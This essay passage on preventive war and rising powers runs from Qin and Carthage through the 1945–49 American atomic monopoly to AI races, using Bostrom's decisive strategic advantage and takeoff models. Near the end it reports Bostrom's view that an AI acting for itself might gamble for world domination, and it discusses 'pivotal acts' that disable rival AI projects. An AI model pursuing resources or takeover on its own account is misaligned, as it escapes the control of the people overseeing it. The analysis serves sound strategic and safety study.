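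The bombing also made the programme harder to monitor. Shortly before the 2025 attack, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) shows that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran will not let inspections resume until the US military threat ends.

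Force has not made Iran submit either. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026), American analysts in July 2026 did not expect further strikes to soften Iran's terms and saw the two countries as stuck between peace and war. Thousands of people have died, most of them in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen. In early December, CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* described a continuing US naval blockade and Iranian claims that tankers were hitting mines.

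Iran is a poor model for a rival on the verge of world supremacy, because its attackers were far stronger and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But if two such attackers, with control of the air, could gain only about six months' delay, a state trying to stop a near-equal with dispersed or hidden facilities could expect less from a limited strike. It might conclude that attacking was pointless, or that only a much larger war would work.

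### How often fear of decline leads to war

Individual cases cannot show how common preventive war is, and the broader studies disagree, partly because they count different things. Copeland's book examines the two world wars, crises of the early Cold War and a series of older conflicts going back to Athens and Sparta. He concludes that the states that start major wars are typically dominant military powers in decline. In his account, when there are several great powers, a declining state will attack only if it is clearly stronger than each of the others. When there are two, it may attack even if they are about equal, which would make a two-way race for supremacy especially dangerous. His method lets him follow what leaders said to each other about decline. But he chose mainly wars and severe crises, so his cases are of little use for estimating how many declining powers chose not to attack.

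Graham Allison, in *Destined for War* (2017), tried to list every contest since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. He found 16, of which 12 ended in war. Several critics, including Steve Chan in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), object to how Allison selected and classified his cases. Rivalries that ended in war are easier to find in the historical record than peaceful transitions, so the list may overstate how often such contests lead to war. With so few cases, if four peaceful transitions were missing, including them would lower the share ending in war from 75 to 60 percent.

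Allison was not counting preventive wars either. He treats Germany before 1914 as the rising power and Britain as the ruling one, but Copeland argues that Germany went to war because Russia was overtaking it. Allison also lists Japan as the rising power in 1941, though Japan attacked because it expected to fall behind. A state can be rising relative to one rival and declining relative to another, and whether it feels threatened may depend on which rival its generals focus on.

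In one of the peaceful cases, an outside authority took the place of trust. In the late fifteenth century Spain and Portugal both claimed newly discovered lands overseas. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which sets out Allison's cases, credits the pope with preventing a war. Both crowns depended on the Church for their legitimacy, and his decrees carried a threat of excommunication. In 1494 the two countries divided the new lands by the Treaty of Tordesillas, which lasted partly because both wanted to keep other countries out. The pope acted rather like the sheriff missing from Fearon's story of the gunslingers, but no outside authority has a comparable hold over the great powers today.

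Richard Ned Lebow's *Why Nations Fight* (2010) finds that states have usually started wars for reasons other than fear. Lebow examined 94 wars since 1648 that involved great powers or states aspiring to become one, and classified the motives of the states that started them. Standing, meaning the wish for rank and respect, made up 58 percent of the motives, security 18 percent, revenge 10 percent and material interest 7 percent. Preventive wars are only some of the wars fought for security, so they would be a small minority.

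Researchers have to infer motives from a mixed record, and they could classify many of these wars differently. Lebow argues that honour and standing played a large part in causing the war of 1914, while Copeland attributes it to fear of decline. Even if Lebow is right, forming a singleton would not necessarily be safer. Permanent subordination is about as complete a loss of standing as a government can suffer, so a proud state might fight it even if it expected its people to be safe and prosperous under the new ruler.

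Preventive wars may be rare but still cause a large share of war deaths. In *Logics of War* (2013), Alex Weisiger combines a statistical study of wars between states since the early nineteenth century with case studies. He finds that wars that follow large shifts in power tend to be longer and deadlier than other wars. The commitment problem would explain this, since the declining power could not trust the rising power to keep a compromise peace. His finding suggests that a preventive war between great powers would be hard to limit.

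### When rivals fail to combine

A threatened state that finds enough allies can often avoid the choice between war and submission. The political scientist Christopher Layne describes a "seemingly ironclad rule" in international politics since about 1500, by which any power that gains or seeks dominance provokes the other great powers to combine and defeat it. Louis XIV's France, Napoleon's France and Germany in both world wars fit the rule well. In each case, though, the coalition had to fight to keep Europe from falling under one ruler, and the wars killed millions of people in Napoleon's time and tens of millions in the twentieth century.

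In ancient China, unlike in Europe, one state conquered all its rivals. Seven large states competed there in the fourth century BC, and Qin, on the western edge, was not at first the strongest. In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), Victoria Tin-bor Hui attributes Qin's victory partly to reforms it began in 356 BC. Qin gave peasants land in return for taxes and military service, promoted soldiers for success in battle and governed its territory through appointed officials. These reforms let it raise huge armies and absorb what it conquered instead of merely plundering it.

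The rest of her answer concerns Qin's rivals, which knew that Qin was dangerous and formed alliances against it several times. One alliance broke through to Qin's main defensive pass in 296 BC and made it give back land. But the allies also wanted territory from each other, and each preferred to let the others do the fighting. Qin exploited this by offering separate deals and bribing ministers. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, a Qin envoy persuaded the southern state of Chu to abandon its ally Qi by promising it 600 *li* of land, and then claimed to have promised only six. The story may be embellished, but it is an example of a promise that nothing enforced.

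The rivals also misjudged which of them was most dangerous. In 284 BC five states, including Qin, jointly attacked Qi, then one of the strongest powers, and Qi never fully recovered. Qin crushed the army of Zhao in 260 BC, and between 230 and 221 BC it conquered the remaining six states one after another. By then each was too weak to resist Qin alone, and they no longer had much chance of forming an effective alliance.

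Threatened states often failed to combine against the main threat, in China and elsewhere. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (William Wohlforth et al., 2007) examines eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years, including those of the ancient Near East, Rome, India and the Americas before and after European contact, and finds no general tendency towards a balance of power. In a related book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and Wohlforth judge that balanced and unbalanced distributions of power were about equally common. States often failed to combine because each hoped to benefit from the others' efforts, or because they could not tell in time who the main threat was.

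Two conditions explain the results better than the theory of balancing does. A conqueror lasted longer if it could administer what it took, as Qin could. Balance survived more easily where the system kept expanding to include new powers, as Europe's did when Russia and later the United States joined its wars. Neither condition is reassuring about a singleton, because advanced AI might make conquered territory much easier to govern, and a contest for the whole Earth would have no outside power left to enter it. However, the cases are few and very different from each other, so they are more useful for refuting a supposed law than for predicting what would happen next time.

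### States that gave in

Qi, the last of Qin's rivals to fall, spent its final decades mostly at peace with Qin while Qin conquered the others. Qi's chief minister had reportedly taken bribes from Qin. Neutrality spared Qi many battles but left it with no potential allies, and when Qin's army arrived in 221 BC, Qi surrendered with little fighting.

Carthage shows the danger of giving in by stages. In 149 BC, with a Roman army on its way, it handed over hostages and then its weapons, including, by ancient accounts, some 200,000 sets of armour. After it had disarmed, the Romans ordered its people to abandon their city and move inland. The Carthaginians refused, rearmed as best they could and held out for three years, until Rome destroyed the city and enslaved the survivors. They would have had a better chance of resisting before they disarmed, which gives a government that knows this story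 a reason to fight at the first demand.

Modern great powers have sometimes yielded to a rising power without war. Around 1900 Britain conceded naval dominance in the western hemisphere to the United States and settled several disputes on American terms. Britain had more pressing rivals nearer home, above all Germany, and many in London thought they could live with American predominance. Graham Allison counts this among the peaceful cases in his study of rising and ruling powers.

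The Soviet Union's retreat is the more striking example. Between 1989 and 1991 it let its allies in eastern Europe go, accepted a united Germany in NATO and then broke apart. Its leaders could see that they were losing the Cold War, and they had the weapons to start a catastrophic war. Copeland's theory implies that this was a dangerous moment, but the Soviet Union did not attack. Nuclear weapons are one likely reason, since they made war suicidal and protected the country from invasion as it weakened. Mikhail Gorbachev and his circle also hoped for partnership with the West. They were giving up an empire and their claim to equality with the United States, but they did not think they were handing their country to a foreign ruler.

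### Why a global and permanent shift could be different

All of these states lost in a world where power could change hands again. Germany was strong enough to start another war two decades after its defeat in 1918. Japan and the western part of Germany were rich, self-governing countries within a generation of 1945. Even Qin's empire collapsed about 15 years after it unified China. Britain and the Soviet Union could give way knowing that they would keep their own governments and might recover some of what they had lost. If that hope helped make yielding tolerable, then the peaceful cases make forming a singleton look safer than it would be.

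Leaders act on what they believe at the time. Tojo could not know that a defeated Japan would prosper, and Moltke spoke as if Germany's chance would never return. Their choices are some evidence of how a government behaves when it thinks its decline will be permanent, whether or not it is right.

Past cases are a weaker guide to how states would respond to a rapid shift in power. Qin took 135 years from its first reforms to its last conquest, and Russia's rise alarmed Germany for decades before 1914. Rivals had time to see the danger, argue about it and look for allies, yet they often failed to act together. A much faster shift would give them less time for any of this.

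The largest gap in the historical evidence concerns nuclear weapons. The great coalition wars, Qin's conquests and most of Allison's cases predate 1945. Since then, no great power has launched an all-out war against another, and the Soviet Union declined without starting one. But no state has come close to making its rivals' nuclear weapons useless, so these cases don't show what a nuclear-armed government would do if it expected to lose that protection permanently.

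## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. No government has come closer to holding a decisive weapon alone. During those four years, influential people proposed that the United States hand the weapon to a world authority, use it to force the Soviet Union into one, or attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The American government tried only the first of these and lost hope in it within months.

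The United States was ahead, but its position was going to get worse. Its main plan for international control predicted that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. By the logic of preventive war, the United States therefore had more reason to attack than the Soviet Union did.

### The plan for an atomic authority

In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed a detailed plan, much of it the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the plan assumed that inspecting national programmes would not be enough. A United Nations agency would own all the raw material for nuclear fuel, and only the agency could do work that might lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which experts wrongly believed nobody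 could use in a weapon. Inspectors would have an easier job, because any dangerous plant outside the agency's control would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

The agency would guard against cheating mainly by spreading its plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one country seized those on its soil, the others would have warning and could take over the plants on theirs and arm as well. Because any great power could do this, the agency would not have been a singleton, but it would have had more authority over states than any earlier international body.

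President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the agency but left more of the industry in private hands. He also added penalties, and in his speech of 14 June 1946 (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) he demanded that no great power be able to veto them. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be no time for long debate.

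The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a draft treaty to ban atomic weapons. Under the draft, countries would have had to destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time. Only the United States then had any atomic bombs. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto in the Security Council.

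The Commission voted on 30 December 1946. Peter Kihss (1946), who covered the meeting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, reported ten votes for the American principles and none against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. He called the vote a triumph for Baruch. But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan never took effect.

### Why neither side would go first

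Under Baruch's terms, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its remaining knowledge only once the system of control was working and the punishments were in place. Yet one of the agency's first tasks would be to locate all the world's uranium and thorium. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the plan required the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

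The early steps could also have put the Soviet Union in danger. By locating uranium and laboratories, inspectors would have given the United States a list of targets for any later attack. Soviet officials did not expect the agency to be neutral, since the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought any such body would in reality probably be American.

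American officials had a similar objection to Gromyko's order of steps. The United States was sending its soldiers home while a large Soviet army remained in central Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, an official history, gives this as the reason the United States would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. If it destroyed its bombs within three months, it would have no way to make the Soviet Union carry out the rest of the agreement.

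*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, assured American readers that the country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down at any time during the transition, because the main plants would still be on American soil. This advantage also gave Moscow a good reason to refuse. The American drafters left the timetable to later negotiation because they thought it would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether the plan would work.

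It is hard to see what timetable would have satisfied both governments. They could not disarm at the same rate, because the United States had bombs while the Soviet Union had secrecy and a large army. The Soviet Union also could not have regained its secrets after revealing them, whereas the United States would still have known how to build bombs after destroying the ones it had.

The two sides moved closer on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's papers showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By the day of the vote, Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could take some decisions by majority, but he still rejected any punishment that could not be vetoed. Acheson and other American critics thought Baruch was wasting his effort on this point, since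 if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war regardless of the rules.

The negotiations would probably have failed anyway. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 American officials were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what two willing governments could achieve, although they too would have to decide who disarmed first.

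### Bertrand Russell's threat of war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. He later came to believe that only a world government with its own armed force could prevent a far worse war, and that the Soviet Union was the chief obstacle to one. In October 1945 he proposed a confederation that the Soviet Union would be free to join. If it still refused after time to reflect, he thought a war against it would be justified and a pretext would be easy to find.

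Russell developed the idea in *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946). He argued that the West should offer a plan for international government and make clear that it did not want peace at any price. If the Soviet Union refused, he thought the West should apply whatever pressure was necessary, even at the risk of war. He was fairly sure that the Soviet Union would then agree, and he expected war sooner or later if it never did. Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* quotes a passage from the article in which Russell compares yielding to Soviet demands with the appeasement of Hitler, which he had once supported and now regretted.

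His speeches of 1947 were blunter. In one he called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way if the rest of the world insisted on atomic control to the point of war. If the Soviets refused, he said, a war in the next year or two might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin", because only one side would have atomic bombs. That December he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong alliance could offer the Soviet Union a choice between membership and war. If this happened soon, he said, the world might survive such a war and emerge with a single government.

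Russell became less hopeful in 1948, the year of the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet blockade of Berlin. In March he still recommended the threat but gave no opinion on whether it would work. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. That November, after a talk at Westminster School in London, someone asked him about Britain's chances of surviving another war. He replied that if Soviet aggression continued, the alternatives were war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission, and he made it clear that he thought the first was best.

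Newspapers reported that Russell had called for immediate war, and he denied it. In 1953 he blamed a single reporter for the belief that he had supported a preventive atomic war. Marseille published the letter in 1954. According to The Spectator (1996), a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union, and he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

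Scholars still disagree about what to call Russell's position. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, says that Russell publicly supported a conditional form of preventive war, usually believing that the threat would succeed. Perkins finds only one case, the letter to Marseille, in which Russell recommended the threat while expecting it to fail. Blitz rejects the term "preventive war" and calls the policy a conditional threat meant to avoid war. The philosopher Douglas Lackey had argued earlier that an ultimatum demanding the end of a country's sovereignty hardly differs from a plain call for war. Perkins replies that Russell wanted the Soviet Union to give up only its right to arm and make war, and would have let it remain socialist.

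But a disarmed Soviet Union could not have held the alliance to that limit, and Rome's treatment of Carthage was a bad precedent. Threatening war can make refusing more dangerous, but it does not make the victor's promises more reliable. Whether or not the gamble was morally defensible, Russell probably overestimated how readily Stalin would give in.

The limited evidence suggests that Stalin was hard to frighten. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped in 1945 that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to bargain with, but found that it did not. Stalin began the Berlin blockade before he had a bomb. However, nobody gave him the ultimatum Russell had in mind, so it is impossible to know how he would have answered.

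### The calls for preventive war

Others wanted to use force sooner. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured this during the monopoly. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military writer George Fielding Eliot proposed that the United States demand that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan, and bomb Soviet atomic facilities if it refused.

The most famous supporter is John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first atomic bombs and helped found game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. According to an obituary in *Life* magazine in 1957, he said in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, he would ask why not one. A journalist reported this remark after von Neumann's death, and it has no calculation behind it, though people sometimes treat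 it as a conclusion of game theory. His fierce anti-communism may explain it better than his mathematics does.

The monopoly was over by the time he is supposed to have said this. Public talk of preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test, and again after the Korean War began in June 1950. That August, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

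NSC-68, his government's secret strategy review of April 1950, had already considered the idea and rejected it on two grounds. It predicted that an atomic attack would do great damage but would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also predicted that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and so unpopular abroad that a decent international order would be difficult to build afterwards. It did not, however, rule out preemption.

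### Why the United States did not use its monopoly

For most of the monopoly the United States had very few bombs. The U.S. government later declassified the American figures below, and the Soviet figures are estimates.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |

Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have done at short notice. It stored its early bombs in pieces, and a team of about 39 men needed two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them. The stockpile was so secret that even Truman did not receive an official figure until April 1947. The small number shocked him, and any threat at that time would have been partly a bluff.

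A larger attack might not have won the war either. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But the committee did not think the offensive would force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into western Europe, and it feared that the attack would unite the Soviet people behind their government. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, although many were below strength. The western powers had some 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and about 400,000 more elsewhere in western Europe, not counting Britain.

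Russell had assumed that a war before the first Soviet bomb would be short. If Harmon's committee was right, such a war could have been long, with the worst fighting in the countries the United States wanted to protect.

American leaders also thought they had more time. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed wartime science, forecast in 1944 that the lead would last three or four years at most. Their forecast was close, but later planners expected the monopoly to last longer. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, doubted that the Soviet Union had enough good uranium. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

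These mistakes probably helped to keep the peace, because American leaders did not see the end of their monopoly coming. They learned of it from radioactive dust that an aircraft had collected over the Pacific. They also didn't know where the main Soviet atomic plants were, so they could not have relied on a limited strike to destroy them.

Public opinion was a further obstacle. Americans wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Many officials believed they could contain the Soviet Union through alliances and economic aid, and some thought starting a war was contrary to American principles. Truman, who had ordered the bombing of two Japanese cities, told advisers in 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women and children. He still meant to use it if he had to, so his reluctance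 would have done more to prevent an American surprise attack than to prevent nuclear war in general.

### Why the Soviet Union did not strike first

The Soviet Union also had a possible reason to attack. Its main rival had atomic bombs, was building more, and had generals who wanted to use them. If Stalin had thought that the United States would soon be able to dictate terms for ever, he might have seized western Europe while the American stockpile was still tiny.

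Stalin had good reason to wait rather than attack. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb, and in the meantime his army could threaten western Europe if the Americans threatened Soviet cities. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany, and much of the country was in ruins. An attack in Europe would probably have brought the United States into another long war, and the Soviet Union had no practical way to strike the American factories that would build more bombs. It could also stay out of an atomic authority by refusing to join. A state behind in a race for supremacy might not have such good alternatives to war.

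### Restraint or too small a lead

People can draw opposite lessons from the monopoly years. The hopeful one is that a government with a dangerous rival and a weapon no one else has may decline to use its advantage, even when generals and famous intellectuals urge it to. In this view, voters, allies and their own consciences restrain democratic leaders. The other lesson is that the United States was too weak to do much with its advantage. It could have killed millions of people and still not conquered the Soviet Union, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a government would do if it could win easily.

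The second explanation better fits the years up to 1948, when there were too few bombs for the air force's plans. The 1950s give more support to the first. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union perhaps 120. That September, President Dwight Eisenhower wondered in a private memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment. The next year his government formally rejected preventive war. But by then Soviet bombers could destroy cities in western Europe and might have reached some in the United States, so the likely destruction from a war had grown along with the American lead.

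Truman and Eisenhower also had less at stake than the ruler of a state about to gain supremacy or lose its independence. The United States could live with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union as an equal, and neither president was trying to govern the world. Bostrom has used the case to think about a much larger lead. If a new weapon could disable a rival's forces in a few days, with few deaths and no invasion of an ally, most of the practical objections in NSC-68 would disappear. Peace would then depend far more on the conscience of the leading state's ruler, and the monopoly years don't show whether conscience alone would be enough.

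## Whether a decisive lead could prevail without a catastrophic war

The American atomic monopoly fell far short of what Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Because this definition sets no limit on the damage done in achieving domination, a state might have such an advantage even if using it would bring a catastrophe, such as the loss of half its own cities.

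People who want their country to win the AI race often have in mind something weaker than what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* contrasts that term with the "robust military superiority" that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes as a possible source of American leverage. The United States has been militarily superior to most countries for decades without being able to dictate to Russia or China.

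A leader could try to dominate its rivals by outgrowing, coercing or disarming them. Its chances of success depend on how large its lead can become.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

Bostrom compares the length of the lead with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish it before any other begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and none will get far ahead. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen.

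To estimate how long leads usually last, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both developed. The gaps ranged from about one month, for putting a person into space, to about 60 months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The country that was behind often benefited from spying or published information, and sometimes just from knowing that the technology was possible.

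Bostrom's simplest model of an "intelligence explosion" shows why even a short lead might matter. In the model, an AI system improves at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Human effort alone would double the system's capability every 18 months. The system also works on its own improvement, and it contributes more as it gets better. At the "crossover", it contributes as much as all the humans. From then, its capability doubles in about 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

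The table applies this model to a leader and to a rival seven months behind on the same path. Capability is set to 1 at the crossover.

| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Rival | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 17 | 25.5 | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| Just under 18 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 311 |

The rival is always seven months behind, but the gap in capability grows. Even a rival only one month behind would be one-fortieth as capable as the leader when the leader reached 1,000. These figures are not a forecast, because the model assumes that improvement keeps getting easier as the system gets better, and Bostrom expects physical limits to end this at some point. A very capable AI system would also need factories before it could build weapons.

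Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years could be decisive even if the transition is gradual. He also reports the objection that, to take over the world, a project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, while everyone else was speeding up too. The Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few countries, but those countries kept each other in check.

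He later corrected part of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he imagines two identical cars accelerating on a motorway ramp. If one starts three seconds ahead, it stays three seconds ahead while the distance between them grows. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, those discoveries act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead car gains far less from its head start. So a leader that wanted to dominate would need to keep its ideas secret as well as develop them quickly.

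Secrets might be easier to keep once AI systems do the research. A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that spies could not get the important ideas by recruiting human researchers if no human researcher knew them. Bostrom writes that a follower can fall too far behind to copy the leader, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front.

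### The size of the current lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. American companies were also ahead in scores from September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index of general ability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 on the same index for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it said beat the other leading models that anyone can download. Index points do not translate directly into months, and neither comparison includes unreleased models.

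IAPS argues that China would not lose its place as a great power just because the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would probably be safe. A seven-month lead is therefore dangerous mainly if AI speeds up research enough to widen the gap in capability.

Most of the evidence that this is happening comes from companies with an interest in the answer. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that people still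 had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

An independent test had less impressive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Epoch's broad index of AI capability rose much faster after April 2024 than before, and kept a roughly steady pace into September 2026. That progress is rapid, but so far it does not look like the runaway growth in Bostrom's model.

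### Whether a leader would use its advantage

People with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. Bostrom points out that most people would not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a government that is already rich and secure may be just as unwilling to risk what it has to rule the world. Its leaders may accept moral limits or be content with less than they could get. They may not know whether their advantage really is decisive. They may also distrust each other, since any of them could lose influence once the group no longer needs allies. Even a successful takeover takes lives and costs money.

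Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of these restraints would not apply to an artificial system. An AI could have a goal that more resources would always help it achieve, so a gamble for the whole world might look worthwhile. Its parts also need not compete for power, as the members of a junta do. These differences matter mainly if the AI is acting for itself, because if it only carries out orders, the doubts of the people giving them are still a restraint.

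A leader with no wish to rule might still feel that it had to act before its lead ran out. Some writers on AI safety have discussed a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that changes humanity's course, such as disabling every other advanced AI project. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects that planning such an act does harm before anyone carries it out. Outsiders who learn that a company plans to shut down everyone else's work have a reason to race it, spy on it or attack it, even if the company means well, and their hostility can then seem to justify the plan.

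In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that many people and institutions each do part of the work. He accepts that this takes more coordination but thinks it may be more practical and involve less extreme risk-taking. His objection to one group acting alone is strong when others are likely to discover the plan, and a project employing thousands of people would have trouble hiding it. The objection is weaker if a small group gets so far ahead that nobody else has time to react. But a group that counts on such a lead before it has one is already taking the risk Critch describes.

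### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines how a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson calls the analysis speculative and deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop that country.

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* considers whether AI could raise the growth of world output above 30 percent a year. Income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, according to the paper. An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 30 percent doubles in under three. But fast growth alone does not change the balance between countries, because economies that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes.

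Davidson expects AGI and capable robots to make economic growth speed up. An economy could then invest its output in more labour, in the form of computers and machines, which would produce more output. If so, a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

In his simplified model, an economy that starts with output Y₀ reaches Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after time t, where k sets how fast it grows. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, starts with 40. With k set at 1/1,200 and time in years, the results are as follows.

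| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |
| 19.9 | 12,000 | 119 | 99% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 20, so the last rows only illustrate the direction. The rest of the world's output almost triples by the end, but its relative decline is slow for 15 years and then very fast. In the bargaining model, a rising state cannot offset this kind of sudden loss of power with concessions.

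A country can outgrow the rest in this way only if it produces more than half of world output. Otherwise the others can trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 percent. Its share would reach 73 percent if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, though the share itself can at most quadruple. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

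No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines output everywhere temporarily falling to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leader might accept this loss if growth was fast enough to make it up soon. He worries more about other countries copying the leader's technology. If American AI systems showed German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, American companies would earn money, but the robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that American companies wanted to make, leaving Americans poorer in the meantime. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind.

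Members of such an alliance would have reason to distrust each other. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might prefer that nobody form a bloc in the first place. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and a single country would have a government to stop it from splitting.

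A lead in output could also become permanent if the leading country used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it can be captured only in space. A country that briefly produced 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the energy and materials in the solar system, and still hold them after its rivals had caught up in technology. Without a lasting advantage of this kind, its rivals would eventually catch up in output too.

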